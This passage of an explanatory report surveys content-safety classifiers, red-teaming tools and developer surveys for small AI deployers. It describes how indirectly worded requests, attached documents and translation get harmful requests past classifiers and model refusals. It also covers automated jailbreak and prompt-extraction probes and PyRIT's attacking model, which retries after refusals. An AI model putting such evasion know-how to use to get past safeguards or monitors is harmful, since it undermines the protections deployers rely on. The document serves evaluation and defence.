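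Two free options can also differ from each other. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAI's moderation endpoint with Llama Guard and other open classifiers on 417 harmful prompts, disguised in several ways. In tests with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model, an average of 37 percent of attempts passed OpenAI's checks on both input and output, compared with 16 percent for Llama Guard. Nearly every type of disguise could be detected by at least one classifier. The pass rates alone don't show that Llama Guard is the better choice, because a classifier that flags more messages of every kind, including harmless ones, also lets fewer attacks through.

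### Jev and the newer models

In 2025 a developer could also use a general-purpose model as a classifier, but the results were poor. In Palit and Woods's test, GPT-3.5 Turbo caught 94 percent of the malicious prompts but wrongly flagged 44 percent of the harmless ones. Current models are much better at this, judging by Li and colleagues' October 2026 tests, although those used different prompts.

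Li and colleagues, from Nankai University and Zhongguancun Laboratory in China, gave the same cases to Jev, to five general-purpose models and, where possible, to Llama Guard 3. Each task had 100 harmful and 100 harmless cases. The moderation task used requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. In the injection task, the systems had to decide whether text from an outside tool contained hidden instructions. The phishing task used real emails.

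| System | Moderation: detection / false positives | Injection: detection / false positives | Phishing: detection / false positives | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 79% / 27% | 97% / 0% | 62% / 0% | 0.7 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79% / 15% | 95% / 0% | 64% / 0% | 4.6 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% / 17% | 97% / 0% | 61% / 0% | 3.9 s |
| GLM-5.3 | 88% / 12% | 98% / 0% | 79% / 1% | 11.1 s |
| GLM-5.2 | 81% / 9% | 98% / 0% | 77% / 1% | 8.7 s |
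| GLM-5.1 | 89% / 12% | 98% / 0% | 81% / 0% | 23.9 s |
| Llama Guard 3 | Not tested | 30% / 9% | 52% / 10% | Not given |

Jev was by far the fastest of the six systems in the moderation test and the cheapest, at 4.2 cents per million input tokens. But it flagged more harmless requests than the others. The harmless requests in JailbreakBench were written to resemble the harmful ones, so Jev would probably flag a much smaller share of ordinary messages. The test had only 100 cases of each kind, so differences of a few percentage points could be due to chance.

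The three open-weight GLM models matched or beat OpenAI's closed models on all three tasks, and their lead on phishing was too large to be chance. This is good news for free tools, but Li and colleagues used the GLM models through a commercial service instead of running them on their own hardware, and a five-person company would probably have to do the same. The 9 to 24 seconds needed for a verdict would also be too long for most chatbots.

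Llama Guard 3 did badly, but Meta did not design it to detect injections or phishing. The result shows the risk of installing one free classifier and assuming that it covers everything. Meta offers a separate free model for injections, Prompt Guard 2, and the larger version caught 64 percent of them with 5 percent false positives. The study left Llama Guard out of the moderation task because it can't answer Jev's set of questions, so there is no comparison with Jev on moderation, the job Meta built Llama Guard to do.

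Some decision models are free to download. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) compared 14 decision models at Scale AI on how well they pick the better of two answers, which is a different skill from detecting harm. On 350 pairs that mostly test correctness, Jev chose correctly 82 percent of the time, Cloudflare's open-weight Clef 76 percent, and Kev-4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, 67 percent. The test did not include the highest-ranked models on public leaderboards, partly because they need a GPU with at least 80 gigabytes of memory. If moderation follows the same pattern, a deployer needs expensive hardware to run a good free model, while a hosted one costs very little.

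### What a classifier adds to the model's own refusals

A classifier's detection rate can overstate its usefulness, because blocking a harmful request that the model would have refused anyway protects nobody. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) therefore measured how many harmful requests classifiers catch among those a model would answer.

Karne, at Columbia University, took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and prepared blunt, direct and indirect versions of each. Karne used language models to check that the purpose stayed the same, and two people confirmed this for a sample. Karne then sent each version eight times to Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, and counted a version as answered if the model complied at least once. Gemma answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones.

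Karne tested four free classifiers on the same requests: Llama Guard 3, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard. Karne set each classifier's threshold so that it flagged 1 percent of 10,000 ordinary chatbot messages, which makes their detection rates comparable. The table shows roughly how many of the 647 requests would still get an answer with each classifier in place, calculated from Karne's rates.

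| Wording | No classifier | Llama Guard 3 | Qwen3Guard | WildGuard | gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 12 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Direct | 71 | 46 | 22 | 19 | 43 |
| Indirect | 340 | 326 | 252 | 180 | 153 |

Llama Guard 3 flagged 94 percent of the blunt requests (about 608), which would look excellent on an ordinary benchmark. But it prevented only six answers, because Gemma refused nearly all the other flagged requests by itself. A classifier would have helped most on the indirect requests, but Llama Guard 3 caught only 4 percent of those that Gemma answered. WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard did much better, so a deployer's choice among free classifiers matters a lot. The largest model was not always best, since WildGuard stopped more of the direct requests than gpt-oss-safeguard.

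Karne had two automated graders compare the answers with the original requests, because an indirect request may be milder and answering it may do less harm. For 86 percent of the requests that Gemma refused in blunt form but answered in a softer one, both graders judged at least one answer harmful.

Karne argues that the model and the classifiers miss the same requests because both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. To test this, Karne altered Qwen3Guard's internal activity to resemble its usual response to blunt wording, without changing the text. Qwen3Guard then flagged 100 percent of the indirect requests that the model had answered, up from 26 percent. A similar change based only on harmless messages had nearly the same effect, so the classifier was reacting largely to tone. The experiment covered one classifier, but the pattern in the detection rates appeared in all of them.

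Karne also tested three monitors that read the model's internal activity, and combined all seven classifiers and monitors while keeping total false positives at 1 percent. The combination missed 184 of the 344 requests that Gemma had refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly. Used alone, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard missed 153.

Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless messages, each in all three wordings, and its detection rate on answered indirect requests rose from 24 to 89 percent. But it also flagged 9 percent of harmless questions that contain a violent word, such as how to kill a computer process, up from 0.4 percent. More training data and a penalty for changing its verdicts on harmless text cut this to about 5 percent. Karne has published the data and code, so a developer who knows how to fine-tune a model could repeat the work. The tenants' company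 probably couldn't, and would have to wait for a supplier to do it.

A classifier can prevent many more harmful answers when the model behind it rarely refuses harmful requests. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) of the University of Southern California placed Jev in front of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model that refuses little. Without Jev, the model answered 527 of 720 harmful requests, or 73 percent. With Jev blocking every request that scored 0.5 or more, it answered 17, or 2.4 percent. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 3 to 27 out of 250, but these requests came from a set designed to provoke false alarms with questions such as how to choke an opponent in judo.

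Cognetti and Krishnamachari read 40 of the weak model's answers to harmful requests and found 34 harmful and six safe. At that rate, 85 percent, about 450 of the 527 answers would be harmful, and Jev would have prevented nearly all of them.

They also tried letting borderline requests through and having Jev check the answers. This cut refusals of harmless requests to 10 but raised the number of harmful requests answered to 40. Raising the original filter's threshold to 0.765 also led to 10 refusals of harmless requests, but only 33 harmful requests were answered. This result is useful for small deployers because changing one number is much easier than building a second check. Saha has noticed that many people leave a decision model's threshold at 0.5 without testing it.

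These two studies used different requests and thresholds, so their percentages are not directly comparable. A classifier's benefit depends heavily on the model it protects. In an example with invented traffic, a chatbot receives 10,000 harmless messages and 100 bluntly worded harmful ones, and its classifier wrongly blocks 1 percent of the harmless messages, or 100. With Gemma and Llama Guard 3, the classifier prevents about one harmful answer. If the model answers 73 of the harmful requests and the classifier catches 94 percent of those, it prevents about 69.

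A company that runs a small open-weight model, or a model that has lost some of its refusals through fine-tuning, therefore has the most to gain from a free classifier. It might gain as much by switching models. Gemma with no classifier answered 1.9 percent of the blunt requests, a lower share than the weak model answered with Jev in front of it. Gemma is also free to download, but it has about 20 times as many parameters as the weak model and needs much better hardware.

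An extra classifier adds little protection against plainly worded requests when the hosted model is well trained, but it can still help enforce rules that the provider never trained the model to follow. For example, no provider trains a general-purpose model to refuse investment advice in a tenants' chatbot, so a classifier that applies the company's own policy could catch many answers that the model would otherwise give. Neither study measured this benefit.

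### Documents, languages and unfamiliar prompts

Many applications attach documents to a user's question so that the model can base its answer on them. This is called *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG. The tenants' chatbot, for example, might use it to look up the user's lease. The extra text can change a classifier's output even when the documents are harmless.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and the two general-purpose gpt-oss models instructed to act as classifiers, on a collection of 6,795 harmful questions. The classifiers judged each question alone and together with five passages from Wikipedia. On average, the passages reversed 10.9 percent of the verdicts on questions, and most of the reversals turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. The share of harmful questions that the classifiers missed rose by an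 average of 7.3 percentage points. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable, with 24 percent of its verdicts reversed. Among verdicts on the model's answers, an average of 8.4 percent were reversed.

One passage was enough to cause most of the damage, and randomly chosen passages also changed verdicts. Asking the gpt-oss models to reason for longer helped only slightly, as did telling the classifiers about the added context. A developer can avoid part of the problem by checking the user's question before attaching any documents, but the documents then need a separate check because they may contain hidden instructions. A developer who follows a quick-start guide may not realise that the order matters.

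There is less evidence on other languages. Li and colleagues translated their harmful requests into Chinese, and Jev and the five general-purpose models each let through 8 to 14 percent of the requests they had flagged in English. Some of this may be noise for the general-purpose models, which changed 4 to 9 percent of their verdicts when they were given the same text again. Jev changed only 1 percent, so the change of language probably explains most of its misses. Chinese is one of the best-supported languages, so the result is weak evidence about less-supported ones such as Swahili.

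Karne's requests were all in English, so the operator of a Polish chatbot can't rely on a good score there to choose a classifier. Pakzad (2026), in *From Evaluation to Guardrails*, argues that guardrails need the same scrutiny as models, with tests for each language and setting. A large company can pay native speakers to write such tests, but a small one may be at less of a disadvantage than usual if its founders speak their users' language and can write the tests themselves.

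Classifiers can also do well on one collection of English prompts and badly on another. Palit and Woods created many of their attacks with automated testing tools. When they sent the prompts alone, the products missed an average of 35 percent from one tool and 73 percent from another. In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's study, 0.4 percent of the requests in one harmful set were still answered with Jev in place, compared with 7.5 percent in a more difficult set, so a supplier could truthfully advertise either figure.

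Thresholds have the same weakness. Cognetti and Krishnamachari used 60 percent of their prompts to choose a threshold at which the system would refuse no more than 10 percent of harmless requests. On the remaining prompts, it refused 14 percent of harmless requests. Only about 100 of those prompts were harmless, so the difference may be chance, but a small deployer is unlikely to have a larger test set. It could collect harmless examples from its own logs, with users' permission, to measure its false positive rate.

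### The dispute over publishing classifiers

Attackers can download a free classifier with published weights and study it for as long as they need without the supplier noticing. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's new safety tools*, asked several researchers whether OpenAI was wise to publish gpt-oss-safeguard. David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the research institute Mila, said that publication can help attackers as well as defenders because it makes ways of bypassing the classifier easier to develop. Some weaknesses also carry over to closed models, so publication may also harm deployers who don't use the published classifier.

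Nolan also warns that companies may install such a classifier and believe they are safe. The test results support this concern. A developer who read only that Llama Guard 3 flags 94 percent of blunt harmful requests would not expect it to miss 96 percent of the indirect ones that Gemma answers. But commercial products can create the same false confidence, and their customers have fewer ways to check. Several suppliers gave Palit and Woods no access to their products, so their study doesn't show whether those products work.

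Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute accepts that publication may cause some short-term harm but expects it to produce stronger defences in the long run. Karne's work is a good example. Karne could look inside Qwen3Guard, find out why it missed certain requests and retrain it, which an outsider cannot do with a closed product. She and colleagues also published a weakness that developers can now take into account. Such findings help users only if someone improves the classifier and deployers install the new version, and a small company may keep using the old one for years.

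Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that determined attackers will probably succeed anyway, so it is useful to give developers something that stops less determined ones. This seems right for the tenants' chatbot, whose users are more likely to type an abusive message than to spend a week studying its classifier. It is less reassuring for an application that could help someone make a weapon, because one determined user is enough to cause great harm.

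Keeping the weights secret also gives a classifier only limited protection. Anyone can read Jev's recommended questions in TypeSafe's documentation, and Li and colleagues point out that an attacker could cheaply buy access and study its answers. TypeSafe can still watch for suspicious customers and update Jev for everyone at once, whereas a supplier of downloadable weights can do neither.

Mavroudis thinks gpt-oss-safeguard is probably useful to small businesses that couldn't train such a model themselves. But if thousands of them adopt it, they will share its mistakes. John Thickstun, a Cornell computer scientist quoted by Nolan, worries that if the industry adopts OpenAI's standards, it could entrench one company's idea of safety. Because developers write their own policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, this concern applies less to it than to a classifier with fixed categories. It would still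 apply to a company that had no time to write a policy and copied OpenAI's example.

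## Whether evaluation suites and red-teaming tools work for a small team

Even with a good classifier, a small company has to test its finished application. Most of the software for this is free to download, but getting it to run and making sense of the results are harder.

### An audit of safety benchmarks

Researchers publish many evaluation suites, usually called *benchmarks*, with code that anyone can download. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) checked whether the code works. They collected 31 benchmark papers from November 2022 to November 2024 on three topics: prompt injection, jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) and hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact). Their control group was 382 other papers on the same topics.

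Chu and colleagues measured code quality in two ways. Two programs, Pylint and Radon, checked the code for errors and signs that it would be hard to maintain, without running it. Two doctoral researchers, one junior and one senior, also separately tried to run each benchmark's example scripts on a server with four powerful GPUs. They gave up on a benchmark after four hours, and Chu and colleagues counted the better of the two results. The counts here are calculated from the percentages they reported.

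| Outcome | Benchmarks | Share of the 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Ran as supplied | 12 | 39% |
| Ran after repairs | 9 | 29% |
| Did not run | 3 | 10% |
| No code to run | 7 | 23% |

The most common faults were mismatched versions of software libraries and references to folders that didn't exist on the tester's machine. Even the benchmarks that ran took about two hours on average to debug and finish. Only five had flawless installation instructions. Benchmarks did not become more likely to run over the two years, though there were few in each half-year.

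Only 44 percent of the papers in the control group had public code, compared with 87 percent of the benchmark papers, and the control group's Pylint scores were slightly lower.

Repairing a benchmark can also affect its results. When OpenAI changed the commands in its Python library, some benchmarks that used the old ones stopped working. One researcher rewrote the commands, and the other added code to translate them. Both repairs worked, but two companies that report scores on the same benchmark may have repaired it differently and so run different tests.

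Chu and colleagues looked at what predicted benchmark adoption, using citations per day as a rough measure. Benchmarks with a prominent author had more citations, and those with working code had more than those with no public code. Code quality, as scored by Pylint, made no detectable difference. Citations come from researchers, so they don't show which benchmarks companies use. Still, a developer can't assume that the most famous benchmark has well-made code.

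A small company would probably have more trouble than two doctoral researchers who had a large server. But an AI coding agent could now make many of these repairs in minutes, although the company would still need to check that the agent hadn't changed the test.

### How an evaluation framework works

A framework reduces this work by running many different tests in the same way. The UK government's AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs develop *Inspect*, a free framework with more than 200 ready-made evaluations.

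Suppose two people sell bicycle parts online. Their customer-service bot answers questions about deliveries and refunds, and can look up orders. An Inspect test of the bot has three parts.

The *dataset* is a table of questions and expected answers. One row might pair "Can I return a chain I've already fitted?" with "Only if it's faulty." The *solver* gets an answer from the system under test. The simplest solver sends the question straight to a model, without the shop's instructions and documents, so the founders need to write one that sends it to the bot itself. The *scorer* compares the bot's answer with the expected one, either by matching text or by having a second model judge.

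Inspect reports the share of correct answers and saves every exchange in a log that the team can read in a browser. They can try the first 50 questions before paying for a full run.

When a model does the scoring, Inspect uses the model under test by default. This is risky because a model may miss its own mistakes, so the founders should choose a different model for scoring.

### How red-teaming software generates tests

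Somebody has to write the questions for an evaluation suite, whereas red-teaming software supplies its own attacks. Like Inspect, the three tools below are free, but all three belong to large companies.

| Tool | Current owner | Licence | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | MIT | Version 0.3.224 in May 2026, still labelled beta |
| garak | NVIDIA | Apache 2.0 | Version 0.18.0; NVIDIA and outside contributors update it |
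| PyRIT | Microsoft | MIT | Version 1.2.1; Microsoft's AI Red Team and outside contributors develop it |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | MIT | OpenAI has promised to continue the open-source project |

Both licences let a company use and change the software, even in a commercial product. The entry for Inspect comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026). A London nonprofit maintains the ready-made evaluations separately. According to Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0*, only approved contributors can now submit changes, but anyone can report a fault.

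NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* describes a command-line program with more than 190 *probes*, each of which sends prompts designed to cause one kind of failure. For example, one group tries to extract the bot's hidden instructions. A *detector* then checks each answer for that failure. Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, garak sends each prompt five times by default. Garak then reports a failure rate for each probe. NVIDIA says on its *garak* website that it wants to lift the "LLM security poverty line", borrowing Nather's idea.

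Microsoft's *PyRIT* gives a tester more control. The tester chooses a set of prompts and can add *converters*, which translate the prompts, rephrase them, or put them in a Word document. In a multi-turn attack, PyRIT uses one model to write messages to the bot and another to score the replies. If the bot refuses, the attacking model tries a different approach in its next message.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) found PyRIT flexible and powerful but hard for beginners to learn. PyRIT doesn't write a finished report, and many models refuse to write attacks, so the tester has to find one that will. The evaluation probably used an older version, since it stored results in DuckDB, a database that Microsoft no longer lists among PyRIT's options. PyRIT now has a graphical interface and a ready-made scanner, which should help beginners.

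Promptfoo requires the least expertise of the three. The founders describe what their bot is for, then choose *plugins*, which write attacks of a particular kind, and *strategies*, which disguise the attacks or spread them over several messages. Promptfoo's *Getting started* recommends the default set of plugins for anyone unsure which to pick. According to Promptfoo's *How to red team LLM applications*, generating the tests usually takes about five minutes. A model judges the bot's answers, and the report lists each weakness with its severity and a suggested repair.

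*Next Generation of Red Teaming for LLM Agents* (Klein, 2025) contrasts this method with older tools that used fixed lists of harmful prompts. For the bicycle shop, Promptfoo might generate a message from a customer who claims to be collecting a neighbour's parcel and asks for the address. A fixed list would be unlikely to include such a message.

Promptfoo's *LLM security and testing for teams of all sizes* describes a free plan with 10,000 probes a month, where a probe is one request to the application. If every attack took ten messages, the plan would cover 1,000 attacks a month.

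Promptfoo runs on the developer's own computer, but according to Promptfoo's *Architecture*, it requests attacks from the company's cloud service. Developers should therefore leave confidential information out of the description of their bot that they give the tool.

### Automated and expert red teaming

When Microsoft released its red-teaming tool PyRIT in 2024, it wrote that automation "is not a replacement for manual probing". The Cloud Security Alliance agrees that an expert should choose the strategy and interpret the results. Microsoft's advice is more credible because it made the tool, but models have since become much better at writing attacks. Neither organisation supports its advice with a trial comparing how many faults experts and software find in the same application.

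The software is more clearly limited in what it can detect. If the bot writes, "I've refunded your order," PyRIT records the sentence but not whether any money left the account. The founders have to check their order system to find out.

Palit and Woods found that results also depend on which tool generated the attacks, so passing a single tool's tests is weak evidence that a bot is safe.

### A test plan for two people

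The bicycle shop could use Inspect for its own questions, garak for standard attacks and Promptfoo for tailored ones. The founders could then spend an afternoon trying to trick the bot themselves. PyRIT is probably not worth learning for a first test unless they already use Microsoft's cloud, where Microsoft (2025) announced a preview of a hosted red-teaming service that uses PyRIT.

Suppose the bot runs on Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the introductory price and the message lengths used earlier, each answer costs about 0.18 cents. Gemini 4 Argon grades each answer from Inspect and Promptfoo for 0.8 cents, reading 1,000 tokens and writing 200. The number of tests and the hours of preparation are invented, and reading an answer takes two minutes.

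| Step | Calls to the bot | Model cost | Preparation | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 of the shop's own questions, in Inspect | 300 | $2.93 | 19 hours | 10 hours |
| 200 standard attacks, five times each, in garak | 1,000 | $1.78 | 2 hours | 3 h 20 min |
| 500 tailored probes, in Promptfoo | 500 | $4.89 | 2 hours | 3 h 20 min |
| Founders' own attempts | 100 | $0.18 | None | 3 h 20 min |
| Total | 1,900 | $9.78 | 23 hours | 20 hours |

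The founders read all 300 answers to their own questions to check whether they can trust the grader. For garak and Promptfoo, they read 100 answers each, starting with the reported failures and adding a sample of the passes.

The models cost less than $10, while 43 hours of work at $75 an hour would cost $3,225. That is about a quarter of the price assumed earlier for a week of professional red teaming, but the work would still take one of the two founders more than a week. They could save time by having a model draft the questions and then correcting its mistakes.

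Later rounds take much less work. After changing the bot's instructions, the founders can repeat the 300 questions for $2.93 and read only the answers whose scores have changed. If 30 have changed, reading them takes an hour.

Garak runs all its active probes by default, so the founders should choose carefully which ones to use. In one of NVIDIA's examples, a single line of results covers 840 answers. If 150 probes each produced that many, the 126,000 calls would cost the shop about $224, and nobody would have time to read more than a tiny fraction of the answers.

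Small teams should test a copy of their bot with invented customers, because a successful attack on the real one could reveal someone's address or issue a refund. They are better off leaving out probes about biological or chemical weapons. The model provider is better placed to test for those, and some providers, such as OpenAI, may suspend customers who keep sending such requests.

### What 300 clean answers establish

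Suppose the bot answers all 300 of the shop's questions correctly. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^300.

| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 300 tests |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 74% |

A bot that fails 1 percent of the time would pass all 300 tests only about one time in twenty. The founders can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. When there are no failures, dividing 3 by the number of tests approximates this limit. With one failure in 300, the limit rises to about 1.6 percent.

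At a failure rate just under 1 percent, an application that handles 10,000 messages a month could give almost 100 bad answers. To lower the upper bound on the failure rate to 0.1 percent, a small team would need about 3,000 tests with no failures, and reading the answers would take 100 hours.

The calculation holds only if the test questions resemble what customers ask. If the founders wrote them all in tidy English, the result is a poor guide to how the application handles angry customers or customers who write in Polish. Questions from the shop's logs would be better, if customers have agreed to this use.

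The tests must also be independent. Sending 60 questions five times each produces 300 answers but covers far fewer situations than sending 300 different questions. The same is true of garak's 1,000 answers to 200 prompts.

Grader mistakes also weaken the result. If the grader misses half of the bad answers, 300 passes show only that the true failure rate is below about 2 percent. This is the main reason for the founders to read the answers themselves.

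Even a sound limit offers little reassurance against an attacker, who can keep trying until something works. If each attempt has an independent 0.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

### Why a general benchmark is a poor guide

The founders need their own test questions even if they choose a model with a good score on a public benchmark. The failures that would harm them most are wrong promises about refunds and leaks of customers' orders. No public benchmark can check whether a model states the shop's refund policy correctly, since the correct answer is different at every shop.

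A benchmark score also depends on the benchmark's mix of questions. In this invented example, 90 percent of the questions are about weapons and 10 percent are about shop policies, while 99 percent of the bicycle shop's messages are about its policies.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on weapons questions | 1% | 5% |
| Failures on policy questions | 10% | 2% |
| Failures on the benchmark | 1.9% | 4.7% |
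| Failures at the bicycle shop | 9.9% | 2.0% |

Model A looks more than twice as safe on the benchmark but fails almost five times as often at the shop. Benchmarks are still useful for assessing rare, severe harms that a small company can't test for itself, and for ruling out very weak models.

### Who owns the testing firms

A small company that doesn't want to run its own tests could pay an independent firm to run them, but larger companies have bought many of these firms since 2024. The table covers firms that test AI systems or sell guardrails for them. Most of the prices come from Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, and most of the 2025 dates come from Security Careers Help's *The Great AI Security Gold Rush*.

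| Buyer | Firm | Date | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | Robust Intelligence | 2024 | About $500 million (estimate) |
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | April 2025 | $650 million |
| F5 | CalypsoAI | September 2025 | $180 million |
| Check Point | Lakera | September 2025 | About $300 million |
| Zscaler | SPLX | November 2025 | Not listed |
| OpenAI | Promptfoo | March 2026 | Not listed |

Lakera and CalypsoAI, which made two of the three commercial products that Palit and Woods tested, have both been acquired. The reasons Forrester lists for the purchases mostly involve adding to the buyers' existing security products. F5, for example, wanted to add CalypsoAI's defences to its application security suite. That could make the tools harder to buy separately, but it doesn't prove that small customers lost access. Proving that would require the firms' terms and prices before and after each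 sale, and many such firms quote prices only on request.

When OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo, it said it would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for large organisations, and continue the open-source project. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, reported in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that 130,000 developers used the software each month, but they didn't say how many worked at small companies. Six months after the announcement, the free plan still included 10,000 probes a month.

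OpenAI now also sells a managed red-teaming service to enterprise customers and directs other developers to the open-source software (OpenAI, *Red teaming*). A small company can therefore still get the tool but has to run it without help.

Small customers lost the convenience of running evaluations from OpenAI's web dashboard. OpenAI's *Deprecations* scheduled that service to close on 30 November 2026 and recommended Promptfoo as a replacement. Developers now describe their tests in a file and run them from the command line. OpenAI points out that this makes the tests more portable, which helps a company that may change model providers. It also requires more technical skill. A developer called cboisen wrote in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that they couldn't find the export button described in the migration instructions.

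OpenAI's ownership of Promptfoo creates a possible conflict of interest, because developers use the tool to compare OpenAI's models with those of its rivals. Anyone can inspect the published code for bias, but attacks that come from the cloud service are harder to check. If OpenAI ended the free plan, developers could keep using the code under its licence, but they would need another way to generate some of the attacks.

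Other firms still sell to small customers. Enkrypt AI's *Secure your Agents in Production* lists a free plan with basic red teaming and a $149 monthly plan for start-ups. But Confident AI includes its red-teaming module only in its enterprise plan, which has no published price.

For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts which security projects would achieve the most for their cost. An open, curated collection of trusted tools and guidance came first, and specifications for high-quality red teaming came second. Several of the writers work for Irregular, which sells red teaming and could profit from the second project, as they disclose. The collection would probably help the bicycle shop more, because its founders have to choose among dozens of free tools without knowing which ones work. But the experts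 were thinking mainly about advanced AI and national security, so their ranking is only indirect evidence of what small deployers need.

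## What developers say in surveys and interviews

Researchers have also asked developers what they do about safety and what stops them from doing more. Most of this research concerns *responsible AI*, which covers fairness, privacy and explaining a model's decisions as well as safety. Most of the studies looked at older predictive systems, but some of the obstacles probably apply to chatbots too. For example, a developer with no time to check a hiring model for bias is unlikely to have time to check a chatbot for leaks.

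### A review of 161 studies

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of how people in industry practice responsible AI. The researchers started with 45 papers they already knew, searched four computer science databases by keyword, and checked the first 300 results of each query in broader databases such as PubMed. They then went through the papers' references and later papers that cited them until they found nothing new. They included only peer-reviewed studies of people working in industry, which excluded papers that only presented a new tool.

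Interviews were the main method, used in 106 of the studies with an average of 27 participants. Another 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, but only two included controlled experiments. The review is therefore a good guide to the problems people describe, but a poor guide to how many companies have them. The reviewers had all published studies of this kind, and five of the nine work at Microsoft Research, so the 45 papers they started with may favour research on large companies.

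More than 120 of the papers report that companies prioritize building and releasing products over responsible AI. More than 120 also report that even the people assigned to responsible AI work lack the training for it. Over 100 describe guidance and tools that are too general for the product being developed.

Practice has improved since 2023. Participants in earlier studies had often never heard of the free toolkits researchers showed them, while many in recent studies already used them. But some developers misuse them. Deng and colleagues describe developers who tried to make a model fair to women by deleting the column that recorded each person's sex, although a model can often infer sex from other data. Others ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without knowing what the measures meant.

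Deng and colleagues conclude that startups have more trouble than large technology companies getting organisational support for this work. Startups have to move fast to survive, and they have no dedicated team to insist on testing. But the six studies they cite for this all date from 2020 to 2022, before the recent improvements and most of today's chatbots. Since then, small companies may have caught up because hosted models now come with safeguards, or they may have fallen further behind as large companies hired specialists.

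### Three of the startup studies

Hopkins and Booth (2021) interviewed 17 people, most of them at startups, for *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*. Nearly every organisation worried about releasing a biased model, but their ways of finding and reducing bias were underdeveloped. Some companies hire consultants to look for such harms, but Hopkins and Booth consider this unaffordable for organisations like these.

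One startup in the study trained a model on videos of dogs. Each time it retrained the model on new data, performance could drop unpredictably. Large companies often deal with this by training a model several times and keeping the best version, but the startup couldn't afford to. A small deployer that uses a hosted model avoids this expense, but it still has to check what changes when the provider releases a new version.

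Several interviewees relied on their users to catch mistakes. An executive at a medical diagnostics startup called the model's blind spots "low risk", because they might lead to a $300 procedure instead of one costing $50 to $60. Hopkins and Booth write that the patient might disagree. They also cite research showing that people tend to defer to a model even when they would have done better on their own.

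Winecoff and Watkins (2022), in *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at 20 early-stage American startups. Many of them valued careful testing, but the investors and clients they depended on either lacked the knowledge to appreciate it or cared more about other things. A free evaluation suite would not solve this problem, because a company gains little by testing if customers can't tell a well-tested chatbot from a badly tested one. This is also a reason to doubt the assumption, in Laufer and colleagues' basic model, that customers pay more for a safer product.

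*Ethical AI development* (Bessen, Impink and Seamans, 2022), the working-paper version of a study in the review, surveyed 3,790 AI startups in early 2021 and got 225 replies. About 75 percent of the respondents with more than 50 employees had written principles for ethical AI, compared with 60 percent of the smaller ones. Just over half of the startups with principles had given something up to follow them, for example by turning down business or discarding training data. The others had given up nothing, and their principles may not have changed what they did.

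Bessen and colleagues found that, after adjusting for size and location, startups sharing data with a large technology company were 23 percentage points more likely to have AI ethics principles. Startups with experience of the GDPR, the European privacy law, were 24 points more likely to have them. Having raised money by the end of 2019 made no detectable difference. Contact with large companies and regulators may therefore matter more than funding, though large companies may also prefer partners that already have principles. Only 6 percent of the startups contacted replied, and those that care about ethics were probably more likely to reply.

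### The 2025 AI Governance Survey

The startup studies include little about large companies, so they can't measure the gap between small and large. The 2025 AI Governance Survey compares them directly. Gradient Flow, which publishes a technology newsletter, ran it online from February to May 2025, and Pacific AI, an AI governance company, sponsored it. Of the 351 people who responded, Gradient Flow analysed the answers of 316 whose organisations were at least evaluating generative AI. Respondents answered yes or no to whether their organisation had each of these practices.

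| Practice | Small (up to 500 staff) | Medium (501 to 5,000) | Large (over 5,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy on the use of AI | 55% | 81% | 77% |
| Process for following new AI rules | 51% | 70% | 72% |
| Yearly training on safe AI | 41% | 79% | 59% |
| Role or office for AI governance | 36% | 64% | 62% |
| Plan for responding to AI incidents | 36% | 62% | 51% |

Small organisations are behind on all five practices. But medium-sized organisations are ahead of large ones on four of them, so resources alone don't explain the pattern. About a third of the 316 respondents, or roughly 100, came from small organisations. With groups of that size, the 26-point gap in governance roles is too large to be due to chance.

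Gradient Flow warns that a yes answer doesn't show how thorough a practice is. A company could truthfully say it has an incident plan even if the plan is one page that nobody has read. Gradient Flow suspects that very few of the plans cover problems specific to AI, such as biased answers or manipulation of the model.

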